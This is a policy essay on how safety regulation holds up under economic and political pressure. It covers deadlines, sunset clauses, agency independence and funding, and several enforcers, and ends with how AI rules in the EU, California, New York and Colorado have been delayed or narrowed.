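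Boeing was losing billions of dollars a year at the time, although US unemployment was below 4 percent. The FAA could not waive a statutory deadline, so Boeing had to ask Congress for an exemption. The company argued that pilots would be safer if every version of the 737 had the same cockpit. Some pilots agreed, but relatives of the crash victims opposed any change. Congress exempted the two models in the last week of December 2022.

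In exchange, Congress required two safety improvements on every MAX, including those already flying: a further check on the wing's angle to the air, and a way for pilots to silence false alarms. These might protect more passengers than the original deadline would have, because it applied only to new models. But airlines have three years to modify existing aircraft, counted from the certification of the delayed MAX 10. The FAA had not certified the MAX 10 by the end of 2025, so the three years had not yet started.

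In both cases the statutory deadline forced the companies to ask for relief in public, and they got it, but with conditions from Congress that an agency might not have demanded. A more robust deadline would come in stages and require evidence of readiness at each, so that legislators learn about trouble before a shutdown is the only alternative to relief. The technical groundwork would also have to be ready in time, and delays in it were one reason the EU postponed some AI Act deadlines in 2026.

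### The argument over sunset clauses

Permanent and temporary laws differ only in what happens if the legislature does nothing (Gersen 2007, *Temporary Legislation*). This difference matters a great deal because passing any law is difficult. By the 1770s, most American colonial legislatures already had committees to review expiring laws. Alexander Hamilton defended the Constitution's two-year limit on army funding because it would make Congress regularly debate a standing army in public.

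Gersen thinks temporary laws suit newly recognized risks, because legislators know little about them at first. Romano makes a similar case for putting expiry dates on financial laws passed in a crisis. Congress acts before anyone understands what went wrong, and the law then stays in force because repeal needs the agreement of both chambers and the president. An expiry date after five or six years would make legislators review the law once they know more.

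Romano would add safeguards against a careless review. The law would state in advance how to judge its success, for example by whether banks had become safer and whether small businesses were paying more for credit. A panel of outside experts would recommend keeping, changing or repealing it. If the responsible committees did nothing, the recommendation would automatically go to a vote of the full House and Senate.

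The experience of American states offers some support for sunset clauses. In the late 1970s, 35 states passed laws that made their agencies expire unless renewed. Romano cites assessments that the renewal reviews improved how agencies worked and closed some, though no major ones. More recently, Quandt's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* found economic gains where the threat of expiry was credible and renewal was a real decision. But these gains aren't evidence about safety, and where renewal was routine, the expiry dates became mostly symbolic.

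Kysar (2011), in *Lasting legislation*, rejects the basic claim that sunsets give legislators better information or more flexibility.

Coffee's objection to sunset clauses follows from the "Regulatory Sine Curve". A review several years after a crisis would happen when most people had lost interest and the industry was strongest. Coffee also thinks sunsets are unnecessary. According to the summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, flaws in reform laws usually disappear quickly without them, because the industry has every reason to get the flaws fixed.

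Romano replies that unions, public pension funds and trial lawyers also lobby on financial rules year-round, and that businesses often disagree with one another. A review in Congress would attract more attention than an agency's quiet revisions, so if Coffee is right that industry dominates agencies, Romano argues, that is a reason to have Congress decide. This is a good answer to the worry about who controls the review, but it doesn't address the risk of deadlock, because the obstacles to repealing a bad law also make it hard to renew a good one.

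Whether a rule continues or expires by default can change its chance of survival. Suppose the House, the Senate and the president each favor keeping a rule with probability p, independently. A permanent rule disappears only if all three oppose it, so it survives with probability 1 − (1 − p)³. A rule with a sunset clause expires unless all three support keeping it, so its probability of survival is p³.

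| Chance that each favors the rule | Permanent rule survives | Rule with a sunset survives |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| 70% | 97% | 34% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 73% |

The real gap is smaller because the three often belong to the same party. If they always agreed, both kinds of rule would survive with probability p. Divided government protects permanent laws from repeal in Ragusa's figures, but the same disagreement makes a rule with a sunset clause more likely to lapse.

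### Rules that lapse and relief that lapses

The federal ban on assault weapons shows how this works. Congress passed it in 1994 with a ten-year limit, partly because the limit made it easier to win votes. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add an extension to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits. The gun lobby then turned against the bill, and the Senate rejected it. President Bush had said he would sign an extension, but House leaders never held a vote, and the ban expired that September without any member of Congress having to vote for repeal. Romano's automatic vote would have prevented the ban from expiring without a House vote, though the House might still have voted against extending it.

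An industrial safety program lapsed despite even broader support. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress let the Department of Homeland Security set security standards for plants that hold dangerous chemicals, but only for limited periods. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to renew the program. One senator objected to a quick vote in the Senate, and the department's authority expired days later. Two years later, Congress still had not restored it.

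*After the sunset* argues that a rule can keep some of its effect after it expires, since people may keep complying when nobody can punish them. A plant that has built a fence is unlikely to take it down. But it may stop checking new employees against a terrorist watch list, and a plant built later has no duty to put up a fence.

With temporary relief, the same default works in the other direction. Large US banks must meet a leverage ratio, which divides their capital by everything they own or have at risk, however safe. For a year from April 2020, the Federal Reserve's pandemic relief let their parent companies use an easier calculation:

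relief ratio = capital / (total exposure − government bonds − central bank deposits)

A bank with $60 billion in capital and $1,000 billion in exposure has a ratio of 6 percent. If $200 billion of that exposure is in bonds and central bank deposits, the relief raises its ratio to 7.5 percent without any new capital.

The banks lobbied hard to extend the relief, and two senior Democratic senators urged regulators to refuse. On March 19, 2021, with unemployment still about 6 percent, the Federal Reserve announced that it would let the relief expire at the end of the month. Letting it expire required no new rule or vote in Congress, and the banks were the ones who had to persuade officials to act.

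The expiry date protected the rule only from being weakened by neglect. In November 2025, under new leaders and in a growing economy, regulators permanently lowered the leverage requirement for the largest banks through an ordinary rulemaking. Another risk is that temporary measures will be renewed repeatedly, as Congress does with so many temporary tax breaks that tax lawyers call them "extenders".

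A legislature that expects pressure to loosen safety rules in a slump would therefore make the rules permanent and any relief temporary. The effect of a sunset clause depends on what applies after it takes effect. Under the proposal to preempt state AI laws for three years, for instance, the relief would be temporary, because the state laws would apply again if Congress did nothing.

### Fixed duties with adjustable details

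A drawback of permanent rules is that they stay the same when the facts change. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals, in any amount. Chemists could then detect only fairly large traces. As their instruments improved, the ban came to cover almost risk-free pesticide residues in processed food, and in 1992 a federal court ruled that the EPA could make no exception for them. Congress replaced that part of the law in 1996.

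A rule that fixes a dollar amount can also weaken without any lobbying. From 1990 until 2016, the statute capped OSHA's fine for a serious violation at $7,000, and inflation cut the cap's real value by about 45 percent. Congress eventually told agencies to adjust their maximum fines for inflation every year.

The problem is worse in fields that change quickly. Romano and Levin (2021), in *Sunsetting as an adaptive strategy*, recommend sunsets because financial firms invent new products faster than Congress can revise the law. But an expiry date is a drastic way to update a threshold, since the whole duty could lapse.

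The alternative is to set the duty in the statute and let an agency adjust the technical detail. The Clean Air Act requires air quality standards that protect public health with a margin of safety, but leaves the numbers to the EPA. The agency must review the standards every five years, and anyone can sue if it doesn't. The train control law similarly named four kinds of accident that the technology had to prevent, such as collisions between trains and derailments caused by speeding, and left the design to the railroads, which built several different systems. When Congress moved the deadline in 2015, it didn't have to change what the law required the equipment to do.

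The European Union's AI Act applies this idea to the most capable AI models. Legislators wrote the duties into the Act, along with a presumption that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission can change that threshold without a new law.

An industry will then press for changes to the adjustable part. By raising the threshold far enough, the Commission could exempt most companies without repealing any duty. A clause against backsliding would prevent that, but it would also keep the old threshold after cheaper computing had brought ordinary models above it. A legislature could instead let the agency raise the threshold only after publishing evidence that the newly exempt products are safe, not merely that companies are losing money in a recession. It could also let outsiders challenge that evidence in court.

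## Agency independence, funding and several enforcers

A law that leaves the details to an agency protects the public only if the agency can resist pressure to loosen them. Legislatures have tried to help agencies resist by shielding them from elected politicians, and have sometimes let other bodies enforce the same law.

### What independence consists of

American independent agencies have traditionally had some or all of four protections, and each one blocks a different kind of pressure in a downturn.

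| Protection | Pressure it blocks | What it doesn't block |
|---|---|---|
| The president can dismiss the heads only for misconduct or neglect | An order from the White House to drop a rule or spare an industry | Heads who agree with the president |
| Fixed terms that end in different years | A sudden reversal when a slump brings in a new government | A gradual change as terms end |
| A budget outside yearly appropriations | Cuts when the deficit grows | A head who doesn't want to spend the money |
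| The agency's own lawyers decide whom to sue | A Justice Department decision to go easy on a struggling employer | Leniency by the agency itself |

An agency's budget can affect which rules it works on, as well as how many staff it has. Congress can use a yearly spending bill to forbid an agency to work on a particular rule, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Budget* (2026) explains. Congress did this in the 1990s to delay OSHA's ergonomics rule.

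OSHA and the EPA have almost none of these protections. Presidents can dismiss their heads at will, and Congress sets their budgets each year. Most of the rollbacks in workplace safety and pollution happened at agencies that were never independent, so those cases can't show whether independence would have prevented them.

### Two supervisors for the same bank

Banks with a state charter provide a better test. A state supervisor and a federal one (the Federal Reserve or the FDIC) take turns examining many of them, on a schedule fixed by law. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used this rotation to compare the ratings that the two supervisors gave the same bank. In simplified form, the comparison is

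R = a + β·F

Here R is the bank's rating, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and a is the rating that a state supervisor would give it. F is 1 if a federal supervisor examines the bank and 0 if a state supervisor does, so β measures how much stricter the federal supervisor is. Examiners are assigned by a schedule, so federal supervisors can't choose to examine a bank in the years when it is in trouble.

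Federal supervisors were stricter than state supervisors and downgraded banks almost twice as often. The Federal Reserve made 76 percent of the downgrades at banks it supervised with states, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* The FDIC made 65 percent at the banks it shared with states. If each side did half the examinations, the Federal Reserve was about three times as likely as a state to downgrade a bank, and the FDIC about twice as likely.

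State supervisors reversed some of these downgrades at the next examination. Banks also reported worse loans and lower profits under federal supervisors, probably because stricter examiners made them admit losses sooner.

Banks failed more often in states with more lenient supervisors, and repaid less of the government aid they had received. Agarwal and colleagues also found that the more lenient a state was with a particular bank, relative to the federal supervisor, the more likely that bank was to get into severe trouble later. This second finding suggests that the leniency itself did harm, and that weak state economies weren't simply causing both the leniency and the failures.

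State regulators objected to some of the data and to two of the four researchers working for the Federal Reserve. The second objection is fair, but bank failures are publicly documented.

The study attributes the gap partly to how much weight each supervisor gave the local economy and partly to differences in staff and money. It found no support for the theory that state officials were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. The results are good evidence that a supervisor's distance from the local economy matters, but weaker evidence that legal independence does, because state and federal supervisors differ in many other ways.

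### Do independent agencies last longer?

Of 426 federal agencies established from 1946, 251 had disappeared by 1997, according to *Bureaucratic Deaths*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of work by political scientist David Lewis. If the government created agencies at a steady pace and all faced the same constant risk, each had about a 4 percent chance of disappearing per year.

Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, found that agencies insulated from presidential control lasted longer than others. The insulation may not be the whole reason, since Congress may insulate the agencies it cares about most, which it would have defended anyway.

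Hard times don't seem to be especially dangerous for agencies. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004), by Lewis and Daniel Carpenter, starts from the idea that closing an agency costs money up front, so politicians should close fewer agencies when money is short. Among agencies created between 1946 and 1997, closures were less common when deficits were high, as predicted, and also under divided government.

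Carpenter and Lewis also argue that politicians need time to learn whether an agency works, so the risk of closure should start low, rise and then fall. Ragusa found a similar pattern for laws.

Agency survival is a crude measure of whether regulation has weakened, though. An agency can stay open but lose most of its inspectors, and when an agency closes, another may take over its rules.

### When independence protects leniency

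The Federal Home Loan Bank Board was an independent agency, yet it let insolvent savings and loans stay open in the 1980s. Its independence was incomplete, because the White House budget office limited how many examiners it could hire, even as the industry's losses grew. In 1985 its chairman, Edwin Gray, got around the limit by moving the examiners to twelve regional banks that federal hiring rules didn't cover. The savings and loans owned those banks, so the move brought the examiners closer to the industry's influence.

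Legal independence didn't stop legislators from intervening either. In April 1987 four senators met Gray about Lincoln Savings, whose owner had raised large sums for their campaigns and causes. A week later they and a fifth senator, who had also benefited, met Gray's San Francisco examiners. The examiners soon recommended seizing Lincoln. Gray's successor took the case away from them, and the government didn't seize the lender until April 1989. Its failure cost taxpayers roughly $3 billion.

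Protection from dismissal would have made no difference to a regulator who wanted to wait. It can even prolong weak enforcement, because a new president who wants stricter enforcement can't replace a lenient commissioner. Independence keeps policy steadier, so how well it protects the public depends on who is in office when the downturn begins.

### Trump v. Slaughter

US law has now removed most of the protection from dismissal. When Congress created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1914, it let presidents remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." The Supreme Court upheld this limit in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). In March 2025 President Trump fired Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter without claiming any of those grounds. She was told only that her service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities, according to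 NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled 6 to 3 that the firing was lawful and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so anyone who uses that power must answer to the president, and the president must be free to dismiss them. The majority said executive power includes issuing binding rules, deciding cases within the agency, and suing companies for the government. A safety regulator with none of these powers could do very little, so Congress could hardly design a useful new one that escapes the ruling.

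The decision directly covers only the FTC, but members of dozens of other commissions, including the one that regulates toys and other consumer products, have probably lost their protection too. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, argued that the ruling unsettled a practice going back to 1887.

The Federal Reserve is an exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court upheld the protection of its governors because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition". *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes that ruling as narrow: the administration had not let Governor Lisa Cook argue her case before firing her. Sotomayor asked why only an agency that handles monetary policy should be exempt. The exemption also extends to bank regulation, because the same governors write rules for large banks.

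Fixed terms give an agency much less independence if its members can be fired. The credit union regulator normally has three board members, but in 2025 Trump fired two who had years left to serve, leaving only the chairman. The chairman's likely successor was also expected to run the agency alone, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026).

The ruling removes one obstacle for a president who wants to help an industry in a slump, because the president can now fire commissioners who refuse to ease a rule. The agency would still have to justify a repeal in court, as *State Farm* requires, but a president can ask for fewer inspections or lawsuits without that justification.

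Congress can still limit presidents in some ways. The Senate can refuse to confirm a nominee, and Congress can require a minimum number of members, or votes from both parties, before a commission acts. These requirements would make it harder to repeal a rule in a downturn, but would make it just as hard to issue one after an accident. To take powers back from the agencies, Congress would probably need enough votes to override a veto, as Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out.

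### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

Independent funding has also proved weaker than it looked. The Dodd-Frank Act created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) to police mortgages, credit cards and other consumer loans. Congress gave it a single director, whom the president could dismiss only for cause, and money from the Federal Reserve instead of yearly appropriations. The Supreme Court struck down the protection from dismissal in 2020 but upheld the funding 7–2 in May 2024.

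Each quarter the director requests the amount "reasonably necessary" for the bureau's work, and the Federal Reserve has to pay it, up to a yearly cap:

cap = s × $4.98 billion × g

The $4.98 billion is the Federal Reserve's operating spending in 2009. The share s was originally 12 percent, and g adjusts for the growth in public employees' pay since 2013, which was about 38 percent by 2025. With s at 12 percent, the 2025 cap would have been $823 million. In July 2025 Congress cut s to 6.5 percent, which lowered the cap to $446 million, in a budget law that needed only a simple majority in the Senate.

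The bureau's own leadership did more immediate damage. In February 2025 Trump fired the director and put Russell Vought, the White House budget director, in charge. Vought stopped requesting money and ran the bureau on its reserves, which fell from $350 million in April to $115 million in September. An earlier acting director, Mick Mulvaney, had skipped only one quarterly request, in 2018.

| Fiscal year | Cap | Requested | Employees |
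|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $785 million | $729 million | 1,758 |
| 2025 | $446 million | $494 million, before Congress cut the cap | 1,421 |
| 2026 | About $467 million | $221 million in the second and third quarters | 1,174 in March |

In November 2025 the administration gave a legal reason for not requesting money from the Federal Reserve for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The statute funds the bureau from the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings", which government lawyers argued meant profits. The Federal Reserve had been losing money since September 2022, when rising interest rates increased what it paid to banks. On that reading, higher interest rates could cut off funding for the bureau's oversight of consumer loans.

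Three federal judges rejected the argument. In December 2025 Judge Amy Berman Jackson ruled that accepting it "would be tantamount to closing what is left of the Bureau," according to OPB's *Judge orders Trump administration to continue to seek funding for the CFPB* (2025). Vought then requested $145 million but said he disagreed. A California judge ruled against him in March 2026, as did Judge Ann Aiken of Oregon in September. Aiken held that "earnings" means everything the Federal Reserve takes in before expenses, and that the director has a duty to request funds, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of New York v. Vought*.

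In June 2026 an appeals court also blocked a plan to fire nearly two thirds of the CFPB's staff, according to Berry (2026), in *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*. A July agreement with the union put layoffs on hold until the Senate confirms a permanent director. The nominee, Brian Johnson, cleared the Senate Banking Committee on a party-line vote in September.

So the bureau has survived but hasn't done much. AP's *Trump names former CFPB official Brian Johnson to be agency's next permanent* (June 2026) described it as largely inoperable since Trump's return. A court can order a director to ask for money but can't easily make the director investigate lenders. The administration also planned to hand the bureau's lawsuits to the Justice Department, which would have ended the bureau's control of litigation.

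None of this happened in a recession. The funding was vulnerable because one person decided how much to request, and after 2020 the president could replace that person at will. An automatic transfer of a fixed amount would have prevented the dispute over requests, though a hostile director could still have left the money unspent.

### Fees and taxes when revenue falls

Most other financial regulators funded outside the yearly budget process charge fees to the firms they supervise or earn money on investments. How an agency that charges fees fares in a slump depends on how it sets them.

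Suppose an industry has sales of $1 billion and its regulator collects 1 percent of them, or $10 million. If sales fall to $700 million and the rate stays fixed, the regulator loses 30 percent of its budget. If the law instead lets the regulator set the rate to cover its costs, it can still collect $10 million by charging about 1.43 percent. The regulator can then keep its inspectors at work, but firms pay a higher rate when they can least afford it.

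| Source of money | Likely effect of a slump | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| State taxes | Cuts, because most states must balance their budgets | Fewer inspectors within a year or two |
| Federal taxes | Depends on Congress, since the government can borrow | Cuts can come years later, as after 2011 |
| Fees at a fixed rate | The budget shrinks with the industry | Less money when firms are cutting corners |
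| Fees that cover a set budget | The budget holds and the rate rises | Firms lobby for relief from the fee |

The FDIC showed after 2008 how well funding an agency through industry fees can work. It charged banks a special fee in June 2009, and that December it collected almost $46 billion by having them pay three years of ordinary fees in advance. This money went into the deposit insurance fund, which also pays the agency's staff. The FDIC grew from about 4,500 employees at the end of 2007 to more than 8,000 at the end of 2010, mostly to deal with failed banks. Few agencies that rely on taxes could have expanded so quickly in a recession.

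But fees can also make a regulator dependent on the firms it supervises, especially if they can switch regulators. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which let IndyMac backdate its capital, was funded by fees from savings banks. Washington Mutual alone provided 12 to 15 percent of the office's income. A Senate investigation found that examiners had recorded more than 500 serious problems at Washington Mutual over five years, but that the office did little to make the bank fix them. Countrywide switched to the same regulator in March 2007. Washington Mutual failed in September 2008, and Congress abolished the office in the Dodd-Frank Act.

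Fees don't guarantee independence from Congress either. The SEC adjusts its fee on stock sales to match its budget, but Congress still decides the budget. To withstand both a slump and pressure from its industry, a regulator therefore needs fees that cover a set budget, come from many firms and can't be avoided by changing regulators.

### Why several enforcers make a retreat harder

Twenty-one states and the District of Columbia brought one of the three cases that kept the CFPB funded. They sued because they relied on the bureau's consumer complaint data, which the law entitled them to see. The bureau's union and three nonprofit groups brought the other two cases. The administration would have had to win all three to stop the funding.

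States can also bring their own cases against lenders, and they were expanding enforcement as the CFPB retreated, according to Wolak (2026), in *Awaiting the CFPB's next act ahead of Vought's departure*. A simple calculation shows how much this can help. If a federal agency, a state and a private plaintiff each act on a violation independently, with probabilities f, s and p, the chance that at least one acts is

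1 − (1 − f)(1 − s)(1 − p)

Suppose f is 40 percent, s is 20 percent and p is 10 percent. The chance that at least one enforcer acts is then 57 percent. If the federal agency enforces less and f falls to 10 percent, that chance falls to 35 percent. If the federal agency were the only enforcer, the chance would fall from 40 percent to 10 percent.

In a national recession the three enforcers may not act independently. States have less money for enforcement, and private plaintiffs are less likely to sue a company that can't pay. Bankruptcy can also block their claims. When General Motors was restructured in 2009, the new company at first escaped lawsuits over earlier accidents, including some that involved faulty ignition switches. If s and p each fell by half as well, the chance of any action in the example would be about 23 percent.

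Foreign regulators are less exposed to these pressures, because the jobs at risk are usually in another country. China and the European Union grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 before the United States did. In 2015 the EPA and California's air regulator exposed software that Volkswagen had used to cheat on emissions tests. Most of the affected cars were in Europe, but German regulators had not caught the company, which is one of the country's largest employers and is partly owned by the state of Lower Saxony. American regulators had fewer jobs at stake, though that may not be why they caught Volkswagen first.

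Local enforcers risk the most from strict enforcement because the job losses are concentrated in their area. If it closes a plant with 5,000 workers, the layoffs affect 1 percent of the labor force in a state with 500,000 workers, but only about 0.003 percent of the national labor force. The governor answers only to voters in that state. This is consistent with the findings on bank supervisors, and with the gap between state and federal workplace inspectors, which widens when unemployment rises.

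Concern for local jobs affects enforcement most when the danger stays near the workplace. Usually only one state can inspect a factory, and that state also has the factory's jobs. Cars and loans are sold in many states, most of which employ few of the people who make them, so those states can enforce the law with little risk to their own workers' jobs. Most states with AI rules are in the same position.

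More enforcers help only if one can't cancel what another has done. State bank supervisors could raise a rating that a federal supervisor had just lowered, so adding a second examiner made supervision less consistent. When each enforcer can bring its own case, a lenient one can't stop a strict one from acting against a company. But companies may then face conflicting demands and be penalized twice for the same mistake.

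That complaint gives industries a reason to ask for preemption, which can remove many enforcers at once. In January 2004, during the housing boom, the federal regulator of national banks exempted them from most state lending laws, including laws against abusive mortgages. Fees from those banks funded the regulator, and JPMorgan Chase and HSBC switched from state to national charters that year. After the crash, Congress narrowed the exemption and let state attorneys general enforce the CFPB's rules against national banks.

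## How AI rules have fared so far

Governments delayed, narrowed and attacked AI safety rules even while the US economy was growing. Supporters of these changes have mostly argued that strict rules would make their country lose its place in the AI race, or the investment that comes with it. That argument has been most effective against rules that had not yet taken effect.

### The EU delays its high-risk rules

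The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI systems by the risk they pose. It bans a few practices and puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications, scores borrowers or keeps a machine safe. Companies that sell these systems must manage their risks, check the data, keep records and make human oversight possible. Stand-alone systems such as hiring software originally had to comply from August 2, 2026, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices had to comply a year later.

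The Act leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards, in which European standards bodies turn general duties into specific requirements. The law presumes that a company following a standard meets the corresponding duty. According to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline kept up to date by the European Parliament's research service, the European Commission requested these standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. Some national governments were also late in setting up the authorities that would enforce the rules. Companies would therefore have had to comply without an agreed way to show that they had done so.

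In November 2025 the Commission proposed tying the start of the high-risk duties to the arrival of standards or other guidance, as the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) explains. For stand-alone systems, the duties would have begun on

the earlier of (date the Commission declares the support ready + 6 months) and December 2, 2027

If the Commission had declared everything ready on March 1, 2027, hiring software would have had to comply from September 1. AI in products would have had to comply 12 months after the declaration, and no later than August 2, 2028.

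Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, kept the two latest dates and dropped the trigger. Companies now know when the duties will start, but the duties can no longer start early if the standards are ready early.

| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start now |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose AI models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
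| Marking of AI-generated content | August 2026 | Unchanged for new systems, December 2026 for those already on sale |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | – | December 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The EU completed its adoption of the amendment on June 29, 2026, when the Council approved it. The official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), records that decision and Parliament's position on June 16. Parliament's vote was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The European Parliament's timeline instead gives May 29 as the adoption date, while AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*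 (2026), from Slovenia's communications regulator, gives July 8, when the two institutions signed the act. The amendment took effect on July 27, six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun.

### Missing standards or competitiveness?

In the regulation, legislators justify the delay by arguing that keeping the original date without standards, guidance and national authorities in place would have raised costs too much. They cite competitiveness elsewhere in the text, as a reason to help companies that have to follow several sets of product rules at once. Competitiveness was more prominent in the political discussion of the law. Marilena Raouna, a Cypriot minister who spoke for the Council, called the law a step toward "a more competitive European Union", according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

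The pattern of delays suggests that missing standards were a real reason for them. Legislators postponed the duties that depended on those standards and left alone the duties on general-purpose models, even though some of the world's richest companies make those models. But missing standards can't explain everything in the amendment. Legislators also took machinery out of the Act's direct reach, although the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028. They narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI meant only for convenience or efficiency. And companies that once had to ensure their staff understood AI now only have to take measures to support that understanding. That duty had applied since February 2025, so it is an exception to the pattern of weakening only rules that haven't yet taken effect.

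The Commission did not assess the proposal's impact in the usual way, arguing that the changes were technical and left no real policy options to compare. It estimated that the changes would save between €297 million and €433 million. Even if the full amount came in a single year, it would be about 0.002 percent of the EU's annual output. The economic case must therefore rest mostly on benefits the estimate leaves out, such as the earlier launch of products that companies would otherwise delay or release only in other countries.

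The delay will also have a lasting effect, because the high-risk duties apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same design after the duties take effect that December, without meeting them. Under the original date, it would have had to comply from the first sale. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without a redesign. The extra sixteen months could matter for equipment that stays the same for a decade, though perhaps not much for software that companies redesign often.

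Critics who think the Act is too strict are also unhappy with the changes. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the high-risk duties demand too much, that the changes are "more cosmetic than real", and that the EU mainly gave itself more time. The last point is a fair description of the high-risk delay, and the extra time may not be enough. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one of the missing standards, on quality management. If the others are still missing in late 2027, companies will be able to make the same case for another delay. Legislators wrote that the Commission should have the supporting documents ready in time, but only in the preamble, which isn't binding.

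### Where the EU got stricter

The same amendment tightened some rules. It added a ninth banned practice, covering "nudification" apps and similar tools, after a scandal over sexual images made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026. Public anger at a particular product, like the anger at banks after 2008, led to a stricter rule even in a law meant mainly to lighten the burden on companies.

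The amendment also gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, more control over products built on those models. When one company or group makes both the model and the product, the AI Office, rather than a national authority, now usually supervises both. It can inspect premises, demand access to systems and fine companies that refuse to cooperate. It can also charge a company up to 5 percent of its average daily sales for each day it fails to comply. For a company with €10 billion in yearly sales, that is about €1.4 million a day.

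The AI Office needs staff to use these powers. The Commission estimated that it would need the equivalent of 53 full-time employees for its new tasks, of whom it could move 15 from elsewhere and would have to hire 38. Legislators asked the Commission to provide enough people and money, but left the amounts to be decided in the ordinary EU budget.

### California, New York and Colorado

The US Congress has not passed a general AI safety law, so the binding rules come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes a systemic risk. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone kill more than 50 people. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the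 state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and may not punish employees who warn of serious dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

SB 53 requires much less of AI companies than SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut down a dangerous model. Opponents said it would drive AI companies out of California. Newsom objected mainly that the bill covered models based on their size and cost instead of how people used them, but he also worried about limiting innovation.

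New York weakened its RAISE Act considerably before it became law. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's law, SB 53, and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The act is still stricter than SB 53 in some ways. For example, it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

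Colorado's law fared worst. The 2024 version required companies to take reasonable care to prevent software from discriminating in important decisions, such as who gets a job, a loan or a home. It also required them to assess their systems regularly. Governor Jared Polis signed it despite concerns about its effect on the industry, and it was due to start in February 2026. In August 2025, legislators met in a special session, called mainly to close a budget gap, and postponed the law to June 30, 2026. In May 2026, they replaced it with a narrower law that starts on January 1, 2027, and dropped the duty of reasonable care before it had ever taken effect. Under the new law, companies will have to tell people when software plays a significant part in such a decision, and let them correct wrong data and ask for a human review.

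Colorado's delay turned into a rollback within nine months. In past slumps, a court or a fixed date in a law usually brought postponed rules back. Colorado's new date was fixed too, but the legislature could change it again, and the delay gave companies seeking a weaker law about five more months to press for it.

### Washington against the state laws

Federal politicians have also tried to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcement, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025).

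President Trump then tried to discourage state AI laws without going through Congress. His order of December 11, 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to list the most burdensome laws, and states with laws on that list could lose some federal broadband money. The order also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. Colorado's law was the only one Trump criticized by name.

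Trump argued that American companies were racing foreign adversaries and couldn't win under 50 different sets of state rules. He also credited his earlier deregulation with bringing in trillions of dollars of investment. This is an argument for protecting a boom, so it doesn't depend on a downturn.

An executive order can't repeal a state law, though. The administration has to persuade a court that the law is invalid, or find a federal agency with the power to override it. The threat to funding may have more effect, because a state legislature can avoid losing money by dropping a bill, but that effect would be hard to measure.

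Only Congress can override the state laws cleanly. The White House has proposed that it do so without creating any new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft from June, would preempt state AI laws for three years but also require audits of AI developers. SB 53 doesn't require outside audits, so the draft could lead to closer checks on the largest developers while removing state protections against other harms. The draft has no legal force, and either the preemption or the audit requirement could be dropped before a vote.

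### The White House accord

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary safety measures. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that lets the government examine the most advanced AI systems for national security risks for up to a month before their release, if the developer agrees. He had postponed the signing less than two weeks earlier because he feared that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday.

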